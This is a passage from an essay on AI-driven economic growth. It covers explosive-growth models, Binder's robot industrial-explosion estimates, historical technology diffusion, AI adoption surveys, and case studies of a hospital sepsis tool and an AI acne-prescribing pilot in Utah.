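Jones and Tonetti ran the business projection with all tasks eventually automated, with 3% never automated, and with an intermediate case. Growth eventually explodes in the first case and falls to a very low rate in the second, but the paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. Steady growth today is therefore poor evidence against a later explosion.

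The historical estimates are fragile because Jones and Tonetti relied on ChatGPT's research tool to estimate which tasks machines had taken over and when, a step they call heroic. If automation happened at half the tool's estimated rate, the minimum gap for business falls from 3.6 points to 0.1.

*Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) raises a more basic objection. It predicts at least 30% growth by 2040 because automation will come sooner than even the fastest projection assumes. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the divide largely to how seriously economists take weak links. Both explanations are probably needed. Jones and Tonetti base their projections on past rates of automation, including the computer industry's, rather than on AI that can already do all of a scientist's desk work. Their projections are useful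 for a future in which AI resembles earlier technologies, whereas Karnofsky's hypothesis is about a future in which it doesn't.

### Can automation outrun the bottlenecks?

Tasks that AI can't speed up limit progress less as their share of the work shrinks. If they make up 10% of the work this year, 5% next year and 2.5% the year after, the maximum speed rises from 10 times the original to 20 times and then 40 times. Whether growth accelerates therefore depends on how quickly AI takes over the remaining tasks.

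*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models technological progress across a network of research fields. Discoveries in one field help the others, as when better software helps engineers design better chips. Higher output also pays for more research in every field. In the model, growth becomes explosive if these two feedback loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

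If AI does all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, output becomes infinite within six years in a simple simulation based on trends in AI. The researchers find that bottlenecks don't overturn this result as long as AI takes over tasks fast enough. So a field whose own returns are too low to sustain acceleration might still accelerate because of progress in related fields. Estimates for a single field miss this possibility.

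As with Roodman's curves, infinite output is a sign of instability, not a forecast. The simulation also depends on the feedback in software research, which the shortage of computing power for experiments could prevent. The last tasks may be the hardest to automate, so the stuck share could fall quickly at first and then stop falling. Jones and Tonetti agree that fast enough automation can produce an explosion, so the disagreement is about how quickly AI can take over the remaining tasks.

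### A tenth of a percentage point, or 30%?

The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the following decade. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026), he combined estimates of which tasks AI could affect with measurements of how much it had cut costs. For example, if AI cut costs by 15% on tasks that make up 5% of the economy, the total gain would be 0.75%, spread over ten years. Acemoglu expected companies to automate only a limited share of tasks profitably. He also thought the measured savings came mostly from tasks that are easy for AI. Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his data choices and estimated 0.7 points a year, which is still far below explosive growth.

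At the other extreme, Davidson's 2021 report explored what would happen if AI systems took the place of extra people in the old feedback loop. According to *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023), he gave a probability of more than 30% that human-level AI would arrive in time for growth to reach 30% by 2100, which is different from the probability of the growth itself. Jones and Tonetti also list Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu's 2023 work among the studies that find explosive growth possible if AI automates the production of both goods and ideas.

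These estimates differ by a factor of hundreds mainly because they describe different machines.

| Estimate | What AI can do | Does AI research feed back into growth? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acemoglu | a limited share of tasks, at measured savings | no | under 0.1 points a year extra for a decade |
| Jones and Tonetti, business | more tasks each year, at the past pace of business | yes | 2.5% growth by 2075 |
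| Jones and Tonetti, computers | more tasks each year, at the computer industry's pace | yes | nearly 10% growth by 2040 |
| Davidson and colleagues | all software research and 5% of work elsewhere | yes | infinite output within six years |
| Davidson, 2021 | work at human level | yes | 30% growth possible by 2100 |

Acemoglu holds AI's abilities roughly fixed, so his estimate could be accurate for the AI he studied but of little use for judging PASTA. It is also a poor forecast for the decade if abilities keep changing as quickly as they have since 2024. But expecting human-level AI isn't enough reason to side with Davidson. That also depends on whether the AI could do nearly everything or would leave important weak links in place, which a higher score on a reasoning test doesn't establish.

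Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that GDP growth is a poor guide to when particular technologies would arrive. An economy could grow a hundredfold without anyone working out how to upload a brain. Epoch AI points out that people have thought a lot about how capable AI might become but have rarely estimated how hard it would be to develop molecular nanotechnology or an interstellar probe, even with a billion expert AIs. It suggests choosing one technology, stating exactly what the AI can do, and working through the engineering. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky did something similar in 1903, four decades before a rocket reached space, when he showed that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel.

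The dangers could grow quickly even if the economy grows slowly. Jones notes that an attacker has to break only one link in a chain. AI that is superhuman at software engineering but mediocre at everything else might add little to output, yet still help someone hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

### Mathematics and medicine in 2026

MacAskill and Moorhouse had little direct evidence when they predicted in 2025 that mathematics would accelerate more than drug development. There is now a good deal of evidence for the part about mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), though a mathematician disputes who deserves credit for the method. On October 18 OpenAI's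 models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and a computer-checkable version of the proof was ready the next day, according to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026).

Mathematics suits AI unusually well. It needs no laboratory, and a computer can check a finished proof, so AI can try an enormous number of approaches and easily discard the failures. AI could therefore shorten almost all of the work of proving a theorem, which leaves little to act as a bottleneck. The proofs are strong evidence that AI can now do some of the hardest thinking in science, but they provide little evidence about fields where thinking is only part of the work.

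Some work in biology can go quickly too. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that experimental methods would have taken about 80 years to match what it did in one. A 2026 study cited by Bazzichi and his co-authors found that research has since increased on proteins whose structures were previously unknown. But a biologist can't work out everything a protein does from its predicted shape, or whether a drug that acts on the protein will help a patient.

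The evidence on drug discovery is similarly mixed. Bazzichi and his co-authors report that AI speeds up discovery most for drugs of medium novelty, and for companies with enough expertise to recognise false leads. Across the natural sciences, a study they cite found that researchers who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who don't, while the range of topics has narrowed by nearly 5%. This doesn't mean that AI triples progress, because papers vary in value and the researchers who adopt AI may have been more productive anyway.

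A promising drug still has to go through trials in people. A treatment meant to prevent heart attacks over five years takes about five years to test. Institutions also add delays. The US regulator's advisory committee met to consider the Pfizer–BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the companies announced their trial results, possibly in part because the agency must give at least 15 days' notice of such meetings.

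Medicine could advance faster even if each trial stayed slow, because companies can run many at once. If AI chose better candidates, fewer trials would fail, and the same number of patients and years would yield more useful drugs. But when researchers have to learn from one trial before they can design the next, adding more AI doesn't shorten the wait. A century of progress that needed twenty such trials in a row would not fit into a decade.

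## How fast could a physical economy run by robots grow?

Physical production could grow much faster even if AI contributed nothing to scientific research. Today, a company that opens a second factory also needs a second set of workers, and investment can't produce more people. This limits how much is worth building. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment.

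If robots could do all the work in a factory, factories could make the robots that staff them. People could then reinvest most of what the economy produces in more robots, factories and power stations, which would produce still more of each. The very fast growth that might follow is called an industrial explosion. It resembles Karnofsky's Duplicator, except that it doesn't need new ideas.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year. Damon Binder, who has a doctorate in physics, is a researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Karnofsky initiated the project behind the estimate, so it is a detailed but not independent check on his argument.

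### A two-industry example

Suppose robots do all the work in an economy with only two industries, robot assembly and steel. Assembling a robot takes one robot six months, and making the steel for it takes another six. Each new robot therefore requires one robot-year of work. An economy of 100 robots grows fastest with 50 in each industry, and by the end of the year they have made 100 more. If the new robots then start work, the population doubles every year.

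| Change to the example | Working robots after a year | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 200 | 12 months |
| A tenth of the original robots wear out | 190 | 13 months |
| Steel takes twice as much work | 167 | 16 months |
| Half the robots make goods for people | 150 | 20 months |
| Each robot needs a human operator, and there are only 100 | 100 | never doubles |

The bottom row is closest to today's economy. The other changes slow growth without stopping it, because they only increase the work that goes into each extra robot.

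### From two industries to 402

An input-output table lists what each industry buys from every other, such as the electricity that goes into aluminium and the aluminium that goes into aircraft. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s and used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950. His projection was accurate to within a couple of percentage points. The most recent detailed US tables describe 402 industries in 2017, and companion tables record each industry's equipment and buildings.

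Binder's technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, uses 398 of these industries and adds one that makes robots and one that runs data centres. He then looks for a growth rate *g* at which they can all expand together:

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

Here *x* is the list of every industry's yearly output. For each dollar of output, *A* gives the goods an industry uses up, *D* the goods that replace its worn-out equipment, and *B* the equipment and buildings it needs. Nothing is left for consumers. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the highest growth rate such an economy can sustain. That rate also determines the relative size of each industry.

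Binder assumes that a humanoid robot would cost $30,000, since its parts are similar to a car's. If it worked around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour, it would pay for itself in six weeks. The economy would take much longer to double because robots also need mines, power stations and machine tools.

Binder adds the obstacles one at a time. In this table, each row includes the costs in the rows above it.

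| | Doubling time if plants keep today's hours | Doubling time if plants run day and night |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computers cost money | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Mining and energy need twice the equipment | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| Construction takes time | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| People consume some of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

The headline figure of about a year therefore assumes that people reinvest everything. With construction delays, the doubling time is still well under two years. Consumption makes more difference, and it depends on how much people choose to save, which can't be determined from industrial tables. The bottom row uses a standard economic formula for saving. In a simpler version where people reinvest half of all output, Binder gets a doubling time of 20 months.

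In the slowest case in the table, output doubles in three years, which is growth of about 26% a year. That is around ten times today's rate but slightly below the usual threshold for explosive growth. These comparisons are rough because Binder measures physical output, not GDP. He avoids GDP because prices would change drastically if machines made almost everything.

His article also says that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not slow growth significantly. But by the figures in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, that increase lengthens the doubling time from about 0.9 years to 1.5 when plants run day and night. The cost of computing is especially uncertain, because the plausible range for the amount needed to match a human brain spans four orders of magnitude.

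The result isn't specific to American industry. With free labour, doubling times in other rich countries mostly fall between 1.0 years in France and 1.8 in Germany. Current production methods may also be a poor guide, because companies chose them when labour was expensive. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder notes that older American factories used more workers and less machinery for the same output, which would suit an economy with cheap robots. By combining old methods with other changes, such as getting rid of offices and building less durable equipment, he reaches doubling times of four to eight months. He acknowledges that several of these changes are quite uncertain.

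### Would materials or energy run out?

Copper is the metal for which declining ore quality matters most. Mined ore has fallen from about 2% copper in 1900 to 0.5% today. Binder estimates that an economy ten times as large would mine ore containing about 0.15% copper and need roughly three times as much equipment per tonne of copper. But metal mining is such a small part of the economy that realistic cost increases add only about a week to the doubling time. Aluminium could also replace copper in most electrical equipment.

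Oil is a more serious limit, because the economy would use up most of the remaining reserves by the time it had quadrupled. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. Binder finds that an economy running on solar panels, batteries and nuclear power would take closer to two years than one to double.

That may be optimistic for solar power. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that the model allows for only four hours of battery storage, far too little for a reliable supply. Binder agreed and added that batteries can be expensive.

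### A slow start

An economy can reach its maximum growth rate only after it has the right mix of industries. In the two-industry example, suppose 90 robots make steel, 10 assemble robots, and none can switch. The 10 assemblers make only 20 robots in the first year. If all the new robots go into assembly, the population rises from 100 to 120, then 180, then 360. With the right mix from the start, it would have reached 800 in the same three years.

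The United States is in a similar position. Machinery makes up 1.1% of its output but would make up about 17% in the fastest-growing economy, and construction would have to rise from about 5% to 20%. In Binder's simplified model of this transition, which has 71 sectors, overall production would take several years to double. Electricity generation is already a large industry and needs a lot of equipment to expand, so it would take about four years to double, then another two to double again. Meanwhile, investors would compete for machinery and construction workers, so physical goods might become more expensive and factories might employ more people.

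Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, check this against actual production figures. They estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, most of which can't yet do much useful work. They suppose that much better robots cause a surge in demand at the end of 2027, while humans still run the factories. In that scenario, they think production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million is plausible.

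New factories account for much of the delay. They can take six to nine months to build in China with unlimited money, but two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest parts are reducers, the gears that let a small motor lift a heavy limb, and current output is enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. Binder's figure is higher than Denain and Rivière's, but theirs doesn't count robots helping to build more robots. Compared with their estimate, his first few years look fast but not absurd.

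Binder thinks that within a decade or so of full automation, everyone in the world could have the living standards of a wealthy American. That would take more than ten times today's physical output. If he is right, radical change would come soon after robots can do all physical work.

### From better-managed workers to nanotechnology

Davidson and Hadshar describe a longer sequence in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note. The sequence begins with AI directing human workers, continues with robot factories that build more robot factories, and ends with nanotechnology (machines that build things at a very small scale).

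In the first stage, workers might wear cameras and microphones so that AI could advise them as they work. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could make individual workers twice as productive and that better management could make firms three times as productive. Office workers moving into manual jobs would add another doubling. Together these make a factor of 12, which they round to 10.

This looks too generous, because it assumes that AI could bring ordinary firms up to the level of the best. *The AI Industrial Explosion* attributes only about a third of the productivity gap between manufacturing plants to differences that AI could plausibly remove. A tenfold rise in physical output would also need far more steel and electricity, which would require new mines and power stations however good the AI's advice was.

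For the robot factories, Davidson and Hadshar estimate a doubling time of about a year in two ways:

- **From factories:** US manufacturers produce value each year equal to about half the value of their physical capital, which suggests a doubling time of about two years. Working day and night under better management could reduce it to a year or less.
- **From robots:** a $100,000 robot that does $240,000 of work a year pays for itself in five months. Allowing for the cost of building new factories quickly raises this to between one and two years, and cheaper design and management bring it back to about one.

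The agreement with Binder is weaker confirmation than it appears, because he and a colleague suggested the factory method. Davidson and Hadshar note that the latest doubling in the world's stock of robots took six years. This indicates how much would have to change, but it doesn't refute their estimate, because that doubling happened with human labour and limited demand.

Growth would then accelerate as experience made robots cheaper. Judging from other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. They estimate the eventual limit by comparing robots to animals. Since fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, they suggest that the number of robots might one day double in days or weeks. In a later podcast, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill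 also discuss the case for weekly doubling.

The evidence here is much thinner than for yearly doubling, which at least starts from records of what factories buy and make. Epoch AI accepts that physical things can double very quickly, as fruit flies do, but considers the analogy weak evidence about AI. A fruit fly grows from food that other organisms have already made, and it doesn't have to manufacture computer chips.

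Engineering estimates are more useful. Epoch AI praises Binder's design of a minimal solar power system that robots could build and that could double in a matter of weeks. This suggests energy needn't prevent very fast growth, but it doesn't show that chip factories could keep up.

### Could robots do all the work?

Binder argues that AI able to do every remote job could also control a robot, because jobs like mechanical engineering and animation already require spatial reasoning and real-time control. He also thinks robot hardware is good enough. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and amputees do farm work and welding with simple two-fingered hooks.

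This is a good reason to expect robots to follow, though perhaps not immediately. Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to master physical tasks later than desk work, partly because data about physical tasks is expensive to collect. Binder's yearly doubling starts only after somebody has done the research needed for capable robots. If PASTA can do only the desk work of a scientist, the industrial explosion could begin years after PASTA arrives.

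Some tasks might also be hard to automate. Binder replies that people freed from all the other tasks could do the remaining ones. If humans still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, and he expects AI to have learned the last tasks by then. At one doubling a year, AI would have just over four years to learn them. The 20-fold figure holds only if former drivers and accountants can do whatever work is left. If that work is repairing the most advanced chip-making equipment, the economy would run short of qualified people much sooner.

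Chips might be a bottleneck for other reasons too. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* doubted that money alone could expand such a complex industry every year, and thought chips might hold up growth by the fourth doubling if not the first. Binder answered that chips make up a small share of the equipment a growing economy needs, so it could expand their production early, though he admitted that he had not investigated this in detail. His reply addresses the cost of chips but not whether factories can double their output on schedule. Input-output tables can't settle that, because they are built on the assumption that twice the inputs always give twice the output. Leontief's work on steel tested this assumption successfully, but only over five years of ordinary change, not over many doublings in a row.

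### Would anyone build it?

Vasco Grilo reposted Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an interview with Binder, on the Effective Altruism Forum. Grilo commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little evidence about how likely it is. That is a fair description of the calculation, since von Neumann's growth rate is a maximum. Binder needs separate arguments to show that people would choose to grow the economy at anywhere near that rate.

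One commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* asked who would be "buying a car every other day". There would be plenty of customers at first, because most people are far poorer than a wealthy American. After a little over three doublings, the economy could meet that demand, and further growth would depend on new wants or on rivalry. Other readers suggested arms races and attempts to remake the world to fit an ideology as sources of demand, neither of which has an obvious upper limit.

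Binder's argument relies mainly on rivalry. Suppose two countries start out equal, and each could grow at a continuous rate of 0.8 a year by reinvesting everything it makes. If one does so and the other reinvests only half, the first will have about twice the output after two years. Countries and companies that wanted to keep up would have to reinvest most of what they made.

Permits and planning rules would slow growth, but the automated economy in Binder's model would still double in about a year and a half if plants ran day and night, even if buildings took an average of two years to become useful and equipment took six months. The model can account for these delays but not for outright refusals, such as a government banning robot factories or residents not giving up their land. Its measure of capital includes equipment, buildings and infrastructure, but not land.

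In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed nine objections to explosive growth and thought most were unlikely to be decisive. They still thought high confidence in explosive growth was unwarranted, partly because nobody knows how strictly governments would regulate AI.

Binder expects regulation to delay the explosion but not prevent it, just as he expects of slow diffusion. If one American state banned the robots, the factories would go to another. If the United States held back and China did not, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. In an economy that doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times the production. Even if both countries agreed to stop, they would have to prevent every other country from acquiring the robots and the AI. Davidson and MacAskill consider whether authoritarian states might have an advantage in the industrial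 race, so that a country could win it despite losing the race to AGI.

This is a strong argument against expecting the whole world to hold back permanently, but a weaker one against expecting a pause of ten or twenty years, particularly if a few governments control the supply of advanced chips. Governments sometimes restrict valuable technology despite foreign competition. In 2026 the United States temporarily placed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 because of its hacking abilities. A long pause would defeat the claim that radical change comes soon after transformative AI. Every country able to build the robots would have to keep refusing until 2100 to prevent the change from happening this century.

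## How long do new technologies take to spread, and how fast is AI spreading?

Most technologies have spread slowly without any government banning them. Diffusion is the spread of a working technology through firms, professions and institutions, together with the reorganisation this requires. It helps to separate four stages:

1. Invention: somebody shows that the thing can work.
2. Product: somebody sells a version that is cheap and reliable enough for ordinary use.
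3. Adoption: people and firms start using it.
4. Reorganisation: they change their buildings, jobs and rules to suit it.

Suppose an insurance company has 1,000 claims handlers. If they all use a chatbot to draft letters, the company has adopted AI and saves a few minutes on each claim. If it lets AI settle the routine claims and keeps 100 people for the disputes, it has reorganised. Reorganisation causes most of the economic effect and most of the delay. But the company would answer yes in both cases if a survey asked whether it uses AI, so we can't learn much about reorganisation by counting users.

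### Why electric motors took four decades

The economist Paul David made American factories the standard example of this delay. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, citing David's 1990 article, reports that in 1900, two decades after the light bulb, only 3% of homes had electric lighting and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery. The motors' share passed 50% only around 1919. By 1929 it was about 78%, and Devine (1983) notes that a factory had first used an electric motor 45 years earlier.

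David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, explain the delay. In a steam-powered factory, heavy overhead shafts and belts carried power to the machines. The cheapest way to electrify was group drive, which kept the shafts and attached a motor to each section of them. This left the factory's layout much the same.

The large gains came from unit drive, in which every machine has its own motor. Without shafts overhead, a factory could be a light, single-storey building, with the machines placed in the order materials passed through them. Workers could change one department without shutting down the whole plant. But a company needed a new building to get all of this, and its old one usually still worked, so tearing it down didn't pay.

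Electricity was also expensive until about 1914 to 1917, when big regional power stations became dominant and its real price fell. The change depended partly on politics, because utilities first had to escape regulation by individual towns.

When the reorganisation finally came, productivity in American manufacturing (its output relative to the labour and capital it used) grew much faster. It had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, but between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, and growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries. Motors were only part of the cause. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and by the early 1920s industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher relative to prices than a decade earlier, which gave employers a strong reason to use labour better.

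The case supports the idea of a long delay, but the delay need not always last four decades. British factories electrified later than American ones but caught up by the end of the 1930s, since they could copy a system that others had already worked out. David and Wright warn against using the dynamo to predict the path of the computer, because that path depends on decisions nobody has made yet. The same warning applies to AI. A chatbot runs on computers that firms already own, so they can start using one without rebuilding their premises. However, reorganising how a firm divides its work can be as hard as rebuilding.

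In the 1920s, one of the most celebrated reorganisations in economic history raised productivity growth to about 5% a year, but only in one sector and for one decade. Growth of 30% a year would need a much larger change, however quickly firms adopted AI.

### Adoption lags across countries

Comin and Hobijn (2010) estimated how long after a technology's invention each country adopted it, using data on 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, they report an average lag of 45 years, which varied widely between technologies and between countries. The World Intellectual Property Organization's *How Do New Technologies Diffuse* extended the method to 31 technologies in 139 countries, including newer digital and energy technologies, and found an average lag of 41 years.

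These averages combine two centuries of technologies and both rich and poor countries, so they are a bad forecast for a new technology in a rich country. Both studies found that the lags have shortened over time. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito measured how quickly countries' levels of use converge. For a typical technology, the gap between countries shrinks by about 4% a year, which would halve it in 17 years. Convergence has been three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones.

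But earlier arrival hasn't always meant heavier use. Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?*, found that poor countries have been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopt technologies but falling further behind in how much they use them. In the World Intellectual Property Organization's data, developing economies use a technology about half as intensively as advanced ones. Comin and Mestieri's finding seems the most useful in the literature for thinking about AI, because it shows that adoption can speed up over two centuries without intensity of use keeping pace.

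It is also unclear which starting date to use for AI, and people who say it is spreading at record speed have usually chosen a late one. Researchers built simple neural networks in the 1950s, and counting from then would make AI's lag longer than the historical average. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was published in 2017, five years before ChatGPT.

### The productivity J-curve

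Output statistics can miss the value of work done early in a reorganisation. A firm might have 100 workers who make 100 units a year. It buys new software and moves 10 workers from production to redesigning how the firm works. Output drops to 90, and statisticians record a 10% fall in productivity, although the 10 workers are building something valuable. Two years later everyone is back in production, making 120 units. Measured productivity has risen by a third from its low point, but it is only 20% higher than at the start. On a graph, it dips and then climbs, roughly like a J.

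Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, estimated the hidden investment that accompanied computers in the United States. Counting it raised the level of productivity at the end of 2017 to 15.9% above the official figure. Their working paper put the gap at 11.3% at the end of 2004. Over those 13 years, the official figures therefore understated productivity growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year. That is a significant error when productivity is growing by 1 or 2% a year, but it is too small to hide explosive growth.

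In 2018, before useful chatbots were available, the working paper looked for the same effect from AI and found that it was small but growing.

The J-curve is a reason to give little weight to weak productivity figures in a technology's first years. But an early dip is no reason to expect a boom later, because investments that never pay off also start with one.

### How many people and firms use AI?

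Individuals adopted AI very quickly. In October 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI said that 800 million people, about a tenth of the world's population, were using it every week.

Firms have been slower to adopt AI. The best American figures come from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which asks a representative sample of businesses every two weeks whether they have recently used AI. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that the share stayed between 17 and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, and that 20 to 23% expected to be using AI within six months. Bigger firms use it more. Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* puts the share at 37% for firms with at least 250 employees.

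Firms have become good at predicting their own use of AI. TechInformed describes a working paper from the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis that compared expectations with outcomes. In the third quarter of 2023, businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25% over six months, but it grew by 14%. At the end of 2025, just over 20% of businesses expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026.

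That is a rise of about three percentage points in half a year, from 18% in the winter. If the share kept rising at that rate, half of American firms would be using AI in 2031. Electric motors' share of all factory power rose by only about two and a half points a year between 1900 and 1919. The comparison favors AI, though, because a survey like the Census Bureau's would have counted a factory with a single motor as a user.

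### Why do the surveys disagree?

Published figures for AI use in the same country and year can differ several-fold, mostly because they measure different things.

A Federal Reserve note (2026) reports that in early 2025 about 9% of firms in the Census survey planned to use AI within six months, and that by the end of June about that many did. Until November 2025 the survey asked about AI in "producing goods or services", but it then began asking about "any of its business functions", which includes marketing, accounts and hiring. Part of the apparent doubling since mid-2025 therefore comes from the new question. Poleg's chart in *Firms using AI* shows a break in the series at that point.

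Estimates of AI adoption also depend on whether a survey counts firms or workers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a study based on a special supplement to the Census survey, found that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, but that these firms employed 32% of workers. For example, if nine firms have 10 employees each, one has 110, and only the large one uses AI, then 10% of the firms use AI but 55% of the workers are employed there. Fewer than 55% of the workers may use AI themselves, since the firm might have only one chatbot in its sales department.

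Surveys of workers also count people who use a chatbot at work on their own initiative. A manager filling in the Census form may not know about them. Neither kind of survey is wrong, but they measure different things, so a headline that compares a worker survey from one year with a firm survey from another can give a misleading growth rate.

### How deep does the use go?

The supplement also asked what firms use AI for. Among firms that use it, 57% do so in three or fewer business functions, with sales among the most common. The other 43%, which use it in more than three, make up less than 8% of all American firms. Use is much higher among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, where 50 to 60% have adopted AI. So a few industries are far ahead of most, which have barely started using AI.

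AI has spread furthest in software. At Anthropic, as described earlier, AI writes most of the approved code but completes only about a quarter of research and development with little human supervision. These two measures aren't directly comparable, but the gap between them fits the general pattern. Even at a company that makes AI, has strong incentives to use it and employs people who understand it better than almost anyone, people handed over the writing of code well before the work as a whole.

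Programming was also an easy place to start using AI, with advantages that nursing and building inspection lack. Like AI research, it is done on computers and gives quick feedback, and programmers could add an AI tool to their existing routine without asking anyone outside the company.

### Productivity and jobs so far

AI's effects on output are harder to detect than its adoption. According to TechInformed, the Bureau of Economic Analysis paper found that the reasons early adopters gave for using AI did not consistently match what later happened in their industries.

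In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers in Denmark in 11 occupations that chatbots ought to affect, such as teaching, journalism and software development, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Workers said chatbots saved them about 3% of their time on average. The economists found no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of the occupations, and could rule out average effects larger than 1%.

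Evidence from the United States is more worrying. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used records from the country's largest payroll company. After late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. There was no such fall among older workers in the same occupations. The comparison accounts for shocks that hit a whole firm, such as a bad year for technology companies, but it can't rule out every other cause. For example, interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and firms may have cut back on junior programmers for reasons unrelated to AI.

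The two results are compatible. A firm can stop hiring beginners without cutting anyone's pay or hours, so a new technology could appear in one set of figures and not the other. Both results also have the same weakness as evidence about late 2026. The Danish surveys date from 2023 and 2024, when most people used AI as a chatbot that answered questions rather than as an agent that carries out whole tasks. The surveys are good evidence that hundreds of millions of people can adopt a technology without much happening to the economy, but they are poor evidence about what agents will do.

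### A hospital tool that missed two thirds of cases

Medicine has adopted some technologies hastily and others cautiously. Sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, is involved in about one in three hospital deaths in the United States, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems supplies record-keeping software to more than half of American hospitals and health systems. In 2018 it released a tool that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts the staff, and hundreds of hospitals began using it.

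In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of a sepsis alert tool on more than 38,000 hospital stays. The tool missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis, Patient Safety Solutions reports. It raised an alert for 18% of all patients, and only 12% of those it flagged had sepsis. By those figures, in a hospital with 1,000 patients, the tool would flag about 180 people, of whom about 22 would have sepsis, and would miss about 44 others who had it.

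The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* traces the failure to how Epic developed the model. Epic identified past cases partly from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and dated the start of each case from when a clinician intervened, so the model learned to recognise sepsis that clinicians had already spotted. Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, accepted that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, and said the two sides differed over how to define sepsis and its onset.

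Epic released a much better version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on about 227,000 hospital visits in four health systems. With the alert level set to catch 60% of cases, 13 to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 7 to 14% for the old version. Staff still get roughly three to seven false alarms for every real one, so a hospital has to decide who answers the alerts and when to silence them.

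In August 2025, seven years after the first version of the tool came out, 95 health care organisations were using the new version and more than 100 were still using the original. Hospitals had installed the original quickly, but many were slow to check whether it worked and slower to replace it. A survey of hospitals that use AI would have counted all of them as successes. The original tool was a simple statistical model, so its failure isn't evidence about what today's AI can do, but the same hospitals have to evaluate and replace today's AI tools.

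### An AI that prescribes acne cream

The second case had the checks from the start. In October 2026, Utah began letting an AI from the company Nolla Health issue new prescriptions for acne. A patient answers a questionnaire, scans their face with a phone, and gets a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes. The AI can only choose from treatments approved in advance. It prescribes creams and gels but no pills, and it doesn't treat minors or severe acne.

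The doctors' role shrinks in stages, according to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026):

| Stage | Patients | What doctors do | Minimum length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | first 100 | two doctors approve every prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| Two | up to 500 | a doctor reviews every case afterwards | 8 weeks |
| Three | later patients | a doctor reviews a 10% sample each month, plus all side effects and escalated cases | until the pilot ends |

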